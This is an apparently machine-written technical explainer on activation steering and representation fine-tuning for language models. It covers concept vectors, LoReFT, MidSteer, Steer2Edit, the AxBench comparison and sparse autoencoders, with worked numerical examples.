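# Structured and composable concept representations for steering and editing language models

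## How a concept becomes an edit to a model's hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one small piece at a time. People usually influence its output by rewording the prompt or by training it further, which changes its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Activation steering instead changes the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it runs, leaving the prompt and weights as they are. Most often, this means adding one fixed list of numbers that represents a concept such as politeness, refusal or the Spanish language. The technique takes little compute and works for many concepts. But each list is derived from a set of examples and has little more than a name to define it, and anyone who wants to combine two concepts has to test whether they work together. Much recent research is therefore about whether these edits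 can be based on explicit concept definitions that combine predictably, as words do in a sentence or functions in a program.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in the transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a second part that processes each position separately. Both parts take their input from a running list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream, and add their output back into it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token's list plus everything that earlier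 layers have added. Its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and can contain hundreds of numbers in a small model or tens of thousands in a large one.

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the final hidden state and a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors number by number and summing the results. The tokens with the highest dot products are the most likely to come next.

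Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a vector that someone adds at layer 13 joins the layers' own contributions and persists unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no general reason to expect the 412th number of a hidden state to represent anything. If concepts have a simple location at all, a direction is a more natural place to look than a single coordinate.

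### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. It grew out of work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". A hidden state can lie along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, which would put a hidden state far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and peaks.

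Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three claims that had shared the name "linear representation hypothesis". The first is that all pairs that differ in a concept differ along the same line. The second is that a linear formula can measure the concept from the hidden state. The third, which steering needs, is that adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept and nothing else. They then proved, under stated assumptions, that adding a suitable vector changes the target concept without changing any "causally separable" concept, meaning one that can vary independently of the target. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot make both changes at once.

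*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof of that theorem applies only to the last layer, where only a dot product separates the hidden state from the output. Most steering happens in the middle layers, where experiments also find the clearest linear structure. Why it appears there is still an open problem. The claim that every concept is a direction also has counterexamples, since some models place the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is well supported but nearly impossible to refute.

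Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is meaningful only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. Even the wording of the concept can affect the result. They describe an experiment on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. A linear formula recovered whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62 to 75% of the time, but accuracy reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours". Such a result shows only that the hidden states contain the information. Finding out whether the model uses it requires an edit.

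### Building one concept vector

Earlier steering methods trained a classifier to push the hidden states or ran a new numerical search for each vector. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, August 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs neither. Turner and colleagues ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and added the difference during later runs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, December 2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds to average out other differences within each pair. Directions can also come from edits learned from examples through training or from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, but most of the field still compares its methods with this contrastive approach.

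Suppose the concept is "answer in Spanish". The first step is to collect pairs of contrasting texts, such as a few hundred questions, each answered once in Spanish and once in English. The two answers should differ only in language. Panickssery and colleagues matched their pairs even more closely, using the same multiple-choice question in both texts and changing only the final letter, A or B, that picked the answer.

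Next, run the model on both members of every pair and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The concept vector v is the mean hidden state with the concept minus the mean without it:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without the concept)

This is the difference in means. It requires no training, and for Panickssery and colleagues it took under five minutes on one graphics processor.

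Researchers usually choose which layer to edit by trying them all. In Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest effects around layer 13 for all seven behaviours they studied. Turner and colleagues tested a vector for the topic of weddings across the layers of the older and smaller GPT-2-XL. It already worked at the first layer and did best at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, against about 2% without the edit. Its effect declined at later layers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the best region depends heavily on the concept, so a study that fixes one layer in advance can make steering look unreliable when a good vector was available at another layer. Its method for narrowing the search is to compute 500 separate difference vectors per concept at each layer and measure how nearly they point the same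 way. Layers with high agreement are more often good for steering.

Agreement is probably not the only factor that determines whether steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes two reasons steering can fail at a layer. The concept may not yet have reached the residual stream, in which case no method can steer it at that layer. It may also be present in a form that does not align with the output, so that adding the difference in means has no effect.

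The remaining choice is the steering strength α, which multiplies v before it is added. The usable range of α lies between values too small to change the output and values large enough to ruin the text. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their multipliers after human readers and a grading model both detected worse writing at high values. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that the position and width of the usable range vary substantially with the concept, the prompt and the method.

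In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why a model is so sensitive to steering strength. They treat the model as assigning a probability to a concept applying, and work with its log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. Examples in the prompt add to the log odds as evidence would. Steering also adds to them, in proportion to its strength, as a change in the starting assumption would. Probability is an S-shaped function of log odds, so equal increases in strength can change the probability by very different amounts. For example, if a concept starts at log odds of −4, a probability of about 2%, and each unit of strength adds 2, then strengths of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of about 12%, 50% and 88%.

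In their tests on five personas with Llama-3.1-8B, this model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities they measured at held-out strengths. But the tests used Yes or No questions, and the probability of "Yes" doesn't show whether a longer text would have become incoherent, so the account explains the lower end of the usable range better than the upper end.

Once the layer and strength are chosen, the edit is a single addition to the hidden state at each step of generation. Panickssery and colleagues add the same vector at every token position after the user's prompt, so each new Spanish word comes from an edited hidden state.

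### Adding and removing in two dimensions

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the Spanish answers give the hidden states (4, 4) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 3), and let the English ones give (1, −2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, −1). The concept vector is

v = (5, 3) − (2, −1) = (3, 4)

and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Now take a new hidden state h = (2, 1). Addition follows the formula

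h′ = h + αv

With α = 1 the result is (5, 5), and with α = 0.5 it is (3.5, 3). A negative α moves the hidden state in the opposite direction.

The other common edit removes a direction. It measures how far h extends along the concept and subtracts exactly that much, which leaves h with no component along v. The measurement needs a vector of length one, u = v / ‖v‖ = (0.6, 0.8), where ‖v‖ is the length of v:

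h′ = h − (h · u)u

Here h · u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, as expected. Using v without rescaling it to unit length gives (−28, −39), which is far from any hidden state in the example.

Addition moves every hidden state by the same amount, including those already far along the concept, while removal moves each state by whatever amount brings its component along u to zero. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that removal by projection is the smallest affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that leaves no linear trace of the concept, provided that the hidden states have mean zero, equal spread in every direction and no correlations between directions. Raw hidden states need not meet those conditions. In the example, the average English answer sits at 0.4 along u and the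 average Spanish one at 5.4, so a state set to zero along u matches neither average.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that it is easy to confuse a vector with the line it spans. In a well-known study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues added a difference in means at its raw length and, in a separate edit, removed the same vector after rescaling it. The vector's length affects the addition, but the removal depends only on the line, so v, 10v and −v would all give the same result. Both edits worked, and the study reported both as evidence for one refusal direction, though strictly the first result concerns a vector and the second concerns a line.

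### What a concept vector lacks as a definition

Someone named the vector (3, 4) "Spanish" because of the texts used to build it, but the vector also carries any other differences between those texts. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reshuffled which letter went with which meaning. In all five reshufflings, the vectors pushed harder towards the old letter than towards the old meaning. On another dataset of moral judgements, they pushed harder towards the meaning. A user could not have told from the vectors alone which case applied.

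The vector (3, 4) also doesn't record how Spanish relates to other concepts. Spanish is a language, a sentence can't be in both Spanish and French, and a Spanish sentence can be concise. A dictionary entry or a type in a programming language can record such facts.

It also doesn't come with a rule for combining concepts. Addition is the obvious candidate for "and", although one edit may change the effect of another, which researchers call interference. There are several candidates for "not", and they produce different hidden states. Starting from h = (2, 1), subtracting v gives (−1, −3), and removing the component along u gives (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting that component twice, a reflection that Gaintseva and colleagues discuss, gives (−0.4, −2.2). Subtracting v also pushes the hidden state towards whatever the contrasting texts contained, in this case English, and "in English" is a much narrower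 instruction than "not in Spanish".

These gaps suggest four tests for any proposal to give concept edits a sounder basis. No single paper presents them in this form, and a method can fail some of them and still be useful.

1. The concept has an explicit definition. For "be concise" this might be "answer in at most forty words, without restating the question". A reader can check an edit against that sentence. A folder of short and long answers is not a substitute, because the short ones may also be blunter or less careful.

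2. The result of combining concepts can itself be combined. "Answer in Spanish" and "be concise" should yield "answer in concise Spanish", and this should be a thing of the same kind, ready to join with "address the reader formally". Vector addition passes on paper, since the sum of two vectors is a vector. The harder requirement is that the sum still means what its parts meant.

3. Effects are predictable on held-out combinations. Someone who has tuned the Spanish edit and the concise edit separately should be able to say what the pair will do before running it. If every combination needs its own tuning, ten concepts already bring 45 pairs and 120 triples.

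4. Unrelated behaviour is left alone. Causal separability helps to say what "unrelated" means. Answers can be Spanish and long, Spanish and short, English and long or English and short, so the Spanish edit should not affect length. It may well make French less likely, and that is no fault. Panickssery and colleagues checked for side effects with a broad examination of knowledge in 57 subjects and found no significant loss. Such a check is worth having, but it is coarse: a Spanish edit could double the length of every answer and still pass.

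## Edits that are learned from examples

To learn an edit, someone specifies the desired output and an optimiser searches for an edit that produces it. A difference in means, by contrast, is computed before anyone sees its effect on the output. Representation fine-tuning, on which much later work builds, grew out of a test in interpretability research of whether part of a network plays the same role as a variable in a small program. The program specifies which values the variable can take and what follows from each, so this work is a natural place to look for explicit concept definitions.

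### Swapping a variable between two runs

The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which a network implements a program if changing a variable in the program and changing the corresponding part of the network always lead to the same result. To check this, researchers run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy that part's values from the source run into the base run. They then compare the new output with the program's output after the same swap. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the program agree.

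*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show why the part should be a subspace and not a neuron. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes AND correctly for all four combinations. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, then outputs "true" if those numbers add up to more than 1.8.

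Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the program, replacing the base's first value with the source's gives "true AND true", which is true. In the network, the hidden numbers are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying the first hidden number from the source to the base gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Rotating the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees before the swap turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the same swap then gives the right answer. This works because the network stores the two inputs along separate directions, neither of which matches a single neuron.

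In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues learn it by gradient descent, a method they call distributed alignment search. The swap itself is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

where h is the base's hidden state and s is the source's. R is a matrix whose rows are directions of length one at right angles to each other. Multiplying a hidden state by R gives its coordinates along those directions, and multiplying by the transpose Rᵀ turns coordinates back into a full-length vector. The formula therefore replaces h's coordinates in the subspace with those of s and leaves everything outside the subspace alone.

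Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to classify whether two pairs of symbols have the same relation, with both pairs equal or both unequal. They found subspaces for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal", and swapping the values in these subspaces between inputs always produced the predicted output. The subspaces did not break down into representations of the individual symbols, which is good evidence that the network had computed the relations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the search to Alpaca, a much larger language model, by learning the size of each subspace along with its direction.

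The test needs some limit on how R may transform the hidden state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a flexible enough transformation can match any network to any algorithm, so passing the test would mean nothing. Most researchers allow only linear maps such as R. This could in principle miss non-linear representations, which some small networks trained on artificial tasks appear to use. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a variable non-linearly.

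### From a swap to a trained edit

The swap needs a source run to copy from. *ReFT* (2024), which introduces representation fine-tuning, replaces the copied coordinates Rs with coordinates that a trained formula computes from h. The result is LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT):

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

- h is the hidden state before the edit, a list of d numbers, and h′ is the hidden state after it.
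- R has r rows of d numbers, again of length one and at right angles. They span the subspace that the edit can change, and r is the rank of the edit.
- Rh holds the r coordinates that h currently has in that subspace.
- W is another matrix with r rows of d numbers, without any restriction on them, and b is a list of r numbers. Together, Wh + b gives the r coordinates that h should have instead.
- Rᵀ turns the difference between the new and old coordinates into a change to the hidden state.

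Both edits from the Spanish vector example are special cases of this formula. Let R be the single row (0.6, 0.8). If W and b are both zero, the formula sets the coordinate along R to zero, which is removal. If W equals R, then Wh and Rh cancel, and the formula adds b times (0.6, 0.8) to every hidden state, which is the vector (3, 4) when b = 5. LoReFT also allows a target that depends on the hidden state. With h = (3, 5), W = (0.5, 0) and b = 1, the target is 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5. The current coordinate is 5.8, so the edit moves h by −3.3 along R, to (1.02, 2.36).

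Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts R, W and b until the edited model assigns a high probability to the desired responses. The edits apply only to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, usually at several layers. They affect the response because information flows from the edited tokens to later ones.

An edit of rank r has r(2d + 1) numbers to learn. With d = 4,096, as in a model of 7 billion parameters, a rank-4 edit at one layer has 32,772 numbers to learn. In one demonstration, it took five examples and under 30 seconds to train an edit of this size to make Llama-2-Chat imitate a chatbot that refuses almost every request. Full applications use more layers and positions, but *ReFT* still reports 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weights.

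How LoReFT compares with LoRA depends on the task. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning with LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% while training parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total, against 74.7% for LoRA with 0.826%. On four sets of arithmetic problems, LoRA scored higher, with 46.9% against 42.6% for LoReFT. One likely reason is that arithmetic answers involve long chains of reasoning, and an edit to the prompt has less influence as the text gets longer. But LoReFT did well at following instructions, which also takes longer text. GPT-4 preferred the responses of an edited Llama-2 7B to those of a reference model 85.6% of the time, against 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for retraining all the weights. The scores for the competing methods come from earlier papers, so these aren't perfectly controlled comparisons.

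*ReFT* also describes a cheaper variant, DiReFT:

h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

This drops the subtraction of the current coordinates and the requirement that the rows be at right angles. DiReFT usually scores slightly lower. More informative for present purposes is an experiment that removed one term of LoReFT at a time and measured average accuracy on the arithmetic problems:

| Edit | What it does | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
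|---|---|---|---|
| h + Rᵀb | adds a fixed vector | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | sets coordinates to fixed values | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | adds an amount that depends on h | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | DiReFT | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The fixed edits have half as many parameters, which may account for part of the gap, but the accuracy seems to come mostly from W. Dropping the subtraction barely lowers accuracy, because Wh − Rh equals (W − R)h and training can absorb the difference into W. This makes it slightly awkward to read LoReFT as "set this variable to that value". The edit in the second row fits that description best, and it does considerably worse.

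### One vector for detecting and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, cut the design down to a single vector w per concept. Their method, ReFT-r1, first computes how strongly the concept is present at each token i:

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

During training it then takes the mean m of the k largest values in the text and adds the vector at that strength to every token:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + mw

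Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), k = 2, and a text has three tokens with hidden states (3, 5), (−2, 1) and (1, 2). The dot products are 5.8, −0.4 and 2.2, so the detection values are 5.8, 0 and 2.2. The mean of the two largest is 4, and each hidden state moves by (2.4, 3.2).

The training objective has two parts, which both train the same vector w. The first trains w as a detector that separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The second trains w as an edit that makes the model likely to write the texts that contain the concept. Together, they should penalise a vector that merely triggers the right output or merely recognises the concept. DiReFT has no such constraint, because it measures the hidden state with W₁ and changes it with W₂, and the two matrices need not be related.

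Wu and colleagues start from a written description of each concept, such as a phrase about the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model writes 72 responses that include the concept, and 72 ordinary responses serve as the contrast. The description affects w only through these 144 texts, so w can also pick up other differences between the two sets, as a difference in means can.

Someone usually still has to choose a trained vector's steering strength, which can require sampling hundreds of responses per vector. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the strength α together with the vector v. Only the product αv reaches the model, so training can change either factor, and they conclude that if one is learned faster, the other must be learned proportionally more slowly. Following ReFT, they edit only a few prompt tokens, which they report can steer better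 than editing every token.

### The order of two edits

Trained edits of this kind don't combine as simply as added vectors do. For example, two rank-one edits with fixed targets could act on h = (3, 5). Edit A sets the coordinate along (1, 0) to 7, and edit B sets the coordinate along (0.6, 0.8) to 2.

If A comes first, the hidden state becomes (7, 5). Its coordinate along B's direction is then 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.2, so B subtracts 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.28, 0.04). If B comes first, the coordinate along B's direction is 5.8, so B subtracts 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (0.72, 1.96). A then changes this to (7, 1.96).

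The second edit reaches its target but mostly undoes the first. After A then B, the coordinate that A had set to 7 is 3.28, close to its original value of 3. After B then A, the coordinate that B had set to 2 is 5.77, close to its original value of 5.8. The hidden state (7, −2.75) satisfies both edits, but neither order reaches it. Reaching it would require solving for the two targets together or alternating the edits many times.

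The order matters because the two directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. If B used (0, 1) instead, both orders would give (7, 2). In LoReFT, however, orthogonal directions aren't enough to guarantee this, because W can act on the whole hidden state. Suppose B uses (0, 1) but sets that coordinate equal to the first coordinate of h. Then A followed by B gives (7, 7), while B followed by A gives (7, 3). B never overwrites A's change, but its target depends on whether A came first. Computing both changes from the original h and adding them would remove the dependence on order.

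*ReFT* avoids the issue in its main experiments by forbidding two edits at the same layer and token position. In an appendix, it tests a combination by splitting one rank-8 edit into two halves of four directions each and training them on separate data, with 1,000 examples per half. One half learns to complete English sentences in German and the other to follow instructions. When asked how to reduce air pollution, the model wrote one short German sentence with only the German half active, an English list of suggestions with only the instruction half, and a list in German with both. The results were similar for a question about stopping a Linux process.

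No training example asked for a German answer to an instruction, so this combination was held out. But the evidence consists of two prompts, without scores. The two halves also belong to one matrix R, whose rows are orthogonal by construction. A German edit and an instruction edit trained independently would have no such guarantee. *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (2025) gives each task its own R, W and b, but it trains them jointly with a network that sets how much of each to apply, so these edits aren't independently trained either.

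### Calculating the edit instead of training it

For some purposes, a formula can replace the training. LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues, finds the smallest affine edit that makes a concept linearly undetectable. It subtracts the overall mean from the hidden state and rescales the space so that the hidden states are uncorrelated and equally spread out. It then removes the concept's direction in the rescaled space, undoes the rescaling, and adds the mean back. In the earlier example, the average hidden states are (5, 3) for Spanish and (2, −1) for English. If there are equally many of each, LEACE moves both averages to their midpoint, (3.5, 1), whereas plain removal sets their component along the concept vector to zero.

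Gaintseva and colleagues extend this approach from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. The usual method for replacement is reflection, which swaps the two concepts. Suppose that, after centring and rescaling, horses lie at (5, 0) and motorcycles at (0, 5). A reflection that sends (5, 0) to (0, 5) also sends (0, 5) to (5, 0), so a request for a motorcycle now produces a horse. Their method, MidSteer, uses the smallest affine edit that gives the source concept the linear footprint of the target concept. In this example, it removes the coordinate along the horse direction and adds the same amount along the motorcycle direction. Horses move to (0, 5), and motorcycles, which have no horse coordinate, stay where they are.

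The experiments show the same difference. In the image generator SDXL, MidSteer, reflection and a version of LEACE adapted for switching were about equally good at turning horses into motorcycles. On prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" stayed at its unedited value of 70.7 with MidSteer but fell to about 53 with the other two methods.

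The result for language is less clear. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and kept four unrelated concepts intact, while reflection at the same nominal strength failed to reduce toxicity and badly damaged the unrelated concepts. But MidSteer's helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the edit suppressed the source concept without visibly adding the target. The experiments used strengths of three and five times the value that the theorem identifies as optimal, so the proof doesn't directly cover them.

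MidSteer suits composition because its formula can handle several source and target pairs at once, which avoids having to choose an order for the edits. However, the experiments switch only one pair at a time. Each pair also has to be estimated from data, with 1,000 samples for the concepts and 50,000 for the general spread of the hidden states.

### Moving a concept vector into the weights

Affine edits such as MidSteer can be merged into a model's weight matrices, so that the edited model runs at its normal speed. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, make a more selective kind of weight edit. They begin with an ordinary difference in means v and ask which parts of the model already write along it. The parts they consider are single attention heads and single neurons in the layers' second part. Each has a matrix M that turns its input into an addition to the residual stream,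 and each gets the update

ΔM = λukᵀ

The three factors have different jobs. The vector u is v at length one, so the update can change the output only along the concept. The vector k, which is Mᵀv at length one, determines which inputs trigger the change. It makes the change largest on inputs for which the component was already writing strongly along v. The number λ sets the size of the change. Sun and colleagues compute it from g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's output for an average input:

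λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / c

Here t is a threshold and c controls the overall size. With t = 0.2 and c = 0.3, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.3 gets about −0.33, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit. The edit strengthens components that usually promote the behaviour and weakens those that oppose it. The method can therefore only adjust contributions the model already makes. If no component writes along v, there is nothing to edit, whereas adding v to the residual stream would still have some effect.

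Sun and colleagues compared the edited models with three steering methods at equal performance on unrelated tasks. Relative to the best of the three, they report average improvements of 17.2% in safety, measured as refusals under attack, 9.8% in truthfulness, and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. Contrastive activation addition came close on safety in one of the two models. The edits for safety and truthfulness mainly affected a few attention heads, while shorter reasoning required small changes to neurons across many layers. If this pattern holds, it would help explain why one vector at one layer works for some concepts and hardly at all for others.

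These experiments control one behaviour at a time. Two updates computed from the original weights could be added together, but if the second were computed after the first was applied, it would start from a different M, and the order would matter again.

### Does a trained edit define a concept?

Unlike a folder of examples, R, W and b specify exactly which subspace changes and by how much, but they don't specify what the subspace means. For any rank above one, rotating the rows of R within the subspace and rotating W and b to match gives exactly the same edit. So an individual row of R or entry of b has no fixed interpretation, even if the subspace as a whole has one.

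The training objective doesn't supply the meaning either, because it rewards any edit that produces the right text. *ReFT* trained a rank-one edit with a fixed target and only 4,097 parameters on the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The edit was applied to the last prompt token at a single layer of LLaMA-7B, and for most choices of layer it made the model reproduce 2,048 tokens without error. The model had very likely seen the book before, and with random sequences the method worked only up to 128 tokens. Even so, it would be odd to call the learned direction a concept. The same section reports that one such edit stored 256 arbitrary pairs of prompts and answers.

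An edit may also work by giving the model a new route to the output instead of setting a variable that the model already uses, a possibility that *ReFT* raises. High task scores don't test for this, but the swap does. If R captures "answer in Spanish", then copying the coordinates in R from an unedited Spanish run into an English run should change the language and little else.

A concept may not always have a single subspace. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, compared a model's hidden states for true and false answers to questions it had answered falsely. The difference varied widely in size and direction between questions, and they conclude that no fixed edit can make all the answers truthful. Some of that variation must come from the subject matter, since two answers to a question differ in more than their truth. The results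 are still evidence against treating "truthful" as one setting of one variable.

A subspace can pass the swap test and still have the wrong name. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved as a yes-or-no variable for "the first word entails the second", with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. But this subspace broke down into one part for each word. It stored which two words were present, and the model computed the entailment later. Someone editing entailment there could therefore write values for particular pairs of words, but not a general value for "yes".

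## Testing whether a concept vector does what its name says

Naming a vector "Spanish" implies that hidden states extend further along it when the text is in Spanish (detection) and that adding it makes the model write Spanish (steering). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out both requirements for directions found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Detection is much easier to test, but there is now fairly strong evidence that vectors that meet one requirement often fail the other.

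### A common test for 500 concepts

Most early studies of steering tried a few methods on a few behaviours, which made their results hard to compare. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare many methods on the same two tests. The methods that need examples, including ReFT-r1, all learn from the same generated texts. The main experiments cover 500 concepts at two fixed layers in each of two Google Gemma 2 models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

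In the detection test, each method scores about 72 new passages per concept. Some passages without the concept are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, such a passage might be about the card game bridge. The metric is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if three passages with the concept score 9, 6 and 4, and three without it score 5, 2 and 1, the passage with the concept scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

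In the steering test, the edited model responds to ten ordinary instructions per concept. Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths, use five of the instructions to pick the best strength for each concept, and report the scores on the other five. A language model acts as the judge. It rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

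score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For example, a fluent response that praises the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question is rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. It scores 0, while a response rated 1 on everything scores 1. An ordinary mean would rank the first response higher, at 1.33 to 1.00. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2.

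No response can score between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.239 means that between 12% and 24% of responses got a non-zero rating on all three points. The rest scored 0, so the average shouldn't be read as a typical response being slightly steered.

The table gives averages over both models and all four layers. For prompting, a language model writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept, and this prompt goes before the instruction. The linear classifier is a direction trained only to separate passages with the concept from passages without it.

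| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer. Among the methods that add a single vector, only ReFT-r1, which trains one vector for both tests, came near the fine-tuned models. Increasing the steering strength couldn't close the gap, because it lowered the instruction rating for every method.

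Prompting also had a bigger advantage on the larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52 and the difference-in-means method stayed at 0.24. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, but a growing advantage is plausible because larger models tend to follow instructions better.

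The detection scores are much closer together. A classifier that only counted the words in each passage, without access to Gemma's hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.914. A score above 0.9 on these passages is therefore weak evidence that a vector captures anything beyond the words that usually go with a concept.

### Sparse autoencoders: directions first, names later

The methods above start with a named concept and look for a vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a language model's hidden states on ordinary text, and someone names the directions afterwards.

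An SAE is a small network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, computes how active each feature is for a given hidden state h:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a vector and bᵢ a number that training sets for feature i. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state from the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant vector b₀:

ĥ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

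If every direction has length one, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), b₀ is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state can be rebuilt exactly from 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 of the third, with a penalty of 5λ. If many hidden states lie along (3, 4), having a feature for that direction lowers the total loss. Researchers hope that directions that lower the loss in this way correspond to concepts.

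Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active over 10 million tokens. The researchers describe the resulting set of features as incomplete, so someone looking for a particular concept may find no feature for it.

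Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and having a language model describe what those texts have in common. To check some of their labels, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a description fitted the text on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), but this kind of check tests only what the feature detects.

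To steer with a feature, one can add its direction dᵢ at a chosen strength, like any other concept vector. Wu and colleagues do this. Templeton and colleagues instead fix the feature's activity at a chosen value α, rebuild the hidden state, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The arithmetic simplifies to

h′ = h + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

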